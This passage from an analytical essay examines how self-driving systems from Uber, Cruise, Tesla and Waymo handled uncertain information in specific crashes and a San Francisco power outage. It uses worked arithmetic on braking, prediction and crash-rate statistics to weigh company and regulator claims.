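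By 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to swerve around her as if she were stationary. Milliseconds later, lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course, and the software dropped the plan. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because those functions behaved erratically, so the car could only slow down gradually. It began slowing and alerted the safety driver about a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.

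Some arithmetic shows how much time the software had wasted. A car braking firmly, at 6 m/s², needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 mph:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 17.9² / 12 ≈ 27 m

The car covered that distance in 1.5 seconds. If it had braked firmly at any earlier point, it could have stopped in time. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, firm braking would have cut the speed of the collision to about 18 mph.

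The software had information about her position for more than five seconds and discarded much of it, so the failure doesn't fit the claim that pattern-learning models cannot cope with missing information. It also didn't need to classify her, because a car should slow for an unidentified object crossing its path, whatever the object is. A planner that received "unknown object, moving left to right at walking speed" would have had enough information to act.

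The human safeguards that might have compensated for the software's errors were also weak. According to Fortune (2019), the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, and Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier. The unit had no formal safety plan. Uber told the board that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is plausible given how early the sensors detected her, but Uber had already studied this crash in detail, so the claim doesn't show how the new software would handle other unusual cases.

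### A wrong prediction in the middle of a turn

In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across oncoming traffic in San Francisco, then braked hard and stopped in the junction. An oncoming Toyota Prius hit it, injuring passengers in both cars. Cummings uses this crash as her main example of poor judgement under uncertainty.

The oncoming car was in a right-turn lane, and Cruise's software predicted that it would turn right, into the same street that the robotaxi was entering. The prediction mattered because the best action depended on it:

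| | Oncoming car turns right | Oncoming car goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi completes its turn | The cars may collide in the side street | The robotaxi may get clear in time |
| Robotaxi stops mid-turn | The oncoming car has room to pass | The oncoming car hits the robotaxi |

Neither action is a safe default. Stopping looks like caution, but it was safe only if the prediction was right.

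Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) says that a safety feature called the reflexive planner ordered the hard braking to avoid a severe front-end collision. In a related filing, Cruise (2022) argued that the prediction was reasonable because of the lane, and that the software had chosen the option with the least potential for a serious collision. Police considered the other driver most at fault, for driving at 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, according to a company statement reported by Euronews (2022). NHTSA, however, said the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or react too little to a sudden change of path, as reported in *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022).

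Cummings, drawing on a report by the car safety expert Michael Woon, objects that the oncoming car could not have turned at that speed. On a corner with a radius of 10 metres, a car whose tyres provide up to 8 m/s² of sideways grip can turn at no more than √(8 × 10) = 8.9 m/s, or about 20 mph. A car doing 40 mph would have to brake first, which takes about 20 metres at 6 m/s². So the prediction was reasonable while the oncoming car was far away, but became less reasonable the further the car travelled without slowing.

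Bayes' rule shows how much difference the speed should make. Suppose 95% of cars in that lane turn right. Suppose also that close to the junction, only 2% of those that turn are still doing 40 mph, compared with 60% of those that go straight. The chance that a car doing 40 mph will turn is then:

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 39%

The percentages are invented, but they show how a prediction based on the lane can be right nearly always and still be wrong when another driver behaves badly. Speeding is common enough that a car has to allow for it, so the police finding does not excuse the software.

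Cruise also reported that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. The same prediction and planning software evidently handled nearly all of those turns, which matters when judging it from a single crash. But a rate estimated from one event is very imprecise. If the true rate were one crash in 22,000 turns, there would still be a 2.5% chance of seeing at most one in 123,560. Cruise gave no rate for human drivers making the same turns.

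### A guess that overruled the lidar

In March 2023, another Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Cummings notes that this surprised experts, because the car had lidar and radar as well as cameras. Cruise attributed the crash to a model that used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the back of this one would be. The lidar had measured the position correctly, but the software rejected that measurement.

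Tracking software has good reasons to combine measurements with expectations. Spray and reflections can produce false readings, and objects rarely jump several metres in an instant. A standard method weights each source by how precise it is. If the expected position is g with a standard deviation of σ_g, and the measured position is m with a standard deviation of σ_m:

combined position = (g/σ_g² + m/σ_m²) / (1/σ_g² + 1/σ_m²)

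Suppose the model predicts that the back of the bus is 20 metres ahead, give or take 0.5 metres, while lidar measures it at 14 metres, give or take 0.1. The formula gives 14.2 metres, close to the lidar reading.

But tracking software often discards readings too far from its prediction, and a common limit is three standard deviations of the difference. Here the limit is 3 × √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 1.5 metres. The readings differ by 6 metres, so the software would discard the lidar measurement and keep the estimate of 20 metres. If the model had given a standard deviation of 3 metres for buses of unfamiliar length, the limit would have been 9 metres and the combined estimate 14.0 metres.

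Cruise may have used a different method, but the example shows how overconfidence at one stage can remove the evidence that would correct it. Adding sensors so that one can reveal another's mistakes is the usual advice, but it works only if the software treats a large disagreement as a sign that its own prediction may be wrong.

Cummings presents the crash as a lesson in keeping models up to date, because a fleet may move to a city with different buses. New training data would help with articulated buses, but a wider margin of error would help with unusual vehicles that nobody has thought to include in that data.

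### Noticing that the cameras can't see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it also introduced software meant to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras' view. This is self-assessment in the sense of Cummings's second claim, since the software is meant to detect when the system's perception of the road is no longer good enough to act on.

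A perception system lists only the objects it detects, so an empty list can mean that the road is empty or that the camera is blocked, dazzled or obscured by fog. The planner has to distinguish these cases early. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car braking at 6 m/s² takes 30² / 12 = 75 metres to stop. If the cameras can see only 60 metres, a car that brakes the moment a stationary obstacle appears still hits it at 13 m/s (30 mph).

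Warning the driver at that moment helps even less. The driver might take two seconds to look up and brake, and in that time the car covers the whole 60 metres and hits the obstacle at full speed. A driver with that reaction time could stop within 60 metres only if the car were already travelling at about 17 m/s (39 mph) or less. The system must therefore recognise poor visibility before there is an obstacle to react to.

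NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including one that was fatal and one that caused an injury. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

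Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version also fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly, and is examining six more recent incidents. It also thinks Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period because of limits in the company's data and labelling.

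These findings support the weaker form of the self-assessment claim, that a signal can exist but arrive too late to use. They don't show how often the system fails, since investigators selected the nine crashes because something went wrong, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many times the software detected glare or fog and warned the driver in time.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks for the figures that would settle this, including the monthly mileage driven with FSD, the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms.

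That last trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of driving minutes, and a detector catches 90% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 5% of clear ones. Over 10,000 minutes, it gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. Drivers will learn to ignore them. Raising the alarm threshold makes alarms more reliable, but the detector then misses more minutes of poor visibility.

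Tesla has defended its reliance on cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk as saying that the cameras became so good that radar only added noise, and that people also drive with eyes and a neural network. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon-counting eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim and for material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

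Fog limits what both cameras and human eyes can see, but drivers can tell when they can't see and slow down, though many don't slow down enough. Musk's comparison with people leaves this out. Cameras alone may be enough for driving if the software can also recognize when it can't see and slow down. Radar would help by detecting some obstacles beyond the visible range and by giving the software readings to check against the camera images.

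NHTSA's letter quotes public statements by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims will be less prepared to take over, so a good warning matters more.

Most of Tesla's detailed response is not public. Newsday (2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment in March. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's web page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 questions.

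The inquiry was still open in mid-October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, but NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective. The article concerns a Tesla that hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this. If he was asleep, a visibility warning could have helped only by waking him.

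### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

During a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis added to the congestion because they waited so long for a person to confirm their decisions. Their software detected that the traffic lights were out. It treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it may also request confirmation from a person that it has made the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

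Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, out of caution, and it had worked in smaller outages. It failed at scale because the requests were correlated. A city-wide outage brings every car to a broken signal within minutes, whereas on an ordinary day one car meets a broken signal while the rest of the fleet drives normally.

Suppose remote assistants can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 120. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front. The stationary cars also block others, which may then need help too. Asking for help now causes more delay than it did when the engineers chose the threshold for asking. A good rule for when to ask would account for the length of the queue, as a hospital's rule for referring scans should.

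Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is sensible, because a dark signal means something different when the whole district has lost power. But it also reduces human checking when the streets are most unusual. Waymo's account doesn't include how many confirmation requests led the assistants to change a car's plan, so readers can't tell whether the checks were mostly wasted or whether removing them carries a risk.

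The law professor Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* focuses on what a car does while it waits. A driverless car that can't continue should reach a stable state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition", and Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He would class a car as highly automated if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a state. If it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it arguably belongs in a lower category.

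Smith also suggests several explanations for the jams, which he labels as speculation. The outage might have cut wireless communication, the cars might have rejected every action the assistants proposed, or the company might have been poor at sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's later account supports the last explanation most directly. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants dealt with them could matter as much as the number of assistants. A system that handles each car separately cannot determine which one to move first.

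Smith thinks Waymo should explain other incidents more fully, including cars that failed to stop for school buses. Those cars should have waited, so making the whole fleet more decisive would not solve both problems.

### What crash rates measure

Waymo says its cars have driven more than 100 million miles fully autonomously. Its researchers have reported in peer-reviewed papers that the cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. This is the strongest evidence that driving software can act well on imperfect information, since those miles included hidden pedestrians, ambiguous gestures and other drivers whose intentions were unknown.

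The comparison has limits, though. Waymo's own employees wrote the papers, and the company decides where and when its cars drive. It paused service in the area during the San Francisco outage, which was probably right, but such pauses mean that some of the hardest conditions contribute few driverless miles. Crash rates also leave out harm that cars cause by stopping without hitting anything, such as by delaying an ambulance.

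Deaths are still too rare for precise comparisons. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drove 100 million miles without a death, its true rate could be as high as 3 per 100 million, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of recording none. Injury crashes are much more common, so a useful comparison of injury rates takes fewer miles.

Tesla's published figures for FSD measure something different, because a person supervises the car. Teslarati reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, compared with Tesla's estimate of 699,000 for the average US driver. Tesla bases its claim of about seven times fewer major collisions on this comparison. Teslas that people drove themselves, with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on, went about 2.1 million miles between major collisions. Cars using FSD went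 only 2.4 to 2.7 times as far as those.

Even that gap could come partly from where people use the system. Suppose major collisions happen every 4 million miles on motorways and every million miles in cities, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 80% of FSD miles are on motorways, 10 million FSD miles would include 8/4 + 2/1 = 4 collisions. If only 20% of manual miles are on motorways, 10 million manual miles would include 2/4 + 8/1 = 8.5. FSD would look more than twice as safe even though it prevented no collisions. A fair comparison has to match the type of road, the weather and the time of day.

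In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and said Tesla appeared to have used misleading and incomplete statistics. Teslarati notes that Tesla accounts for most of the US crash reports involving driver-assistance systems of this type, partly because its cars drive far more assisted miles than its rivals' cars. Neither the raw number of reports nor the ratio Tesla prefers is a good measure of safety.

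A low crash rate would still not show how much pattern learning contributed. Waymo's cars follow a human-written rule for dark traffic signals, and most driverless cars also rely on detailed maps and several kinds of sensor. Failures also involve more than the learned models. Uber's developers chose to disable emergency braking, and a separate safety feature stopped the Cruise robotaxi in the junction. To find out what the learned models contribute, engineers would have to change one part at a time, for example by replaying the same recorded drives with the lidar data removed or the written rules switched off.
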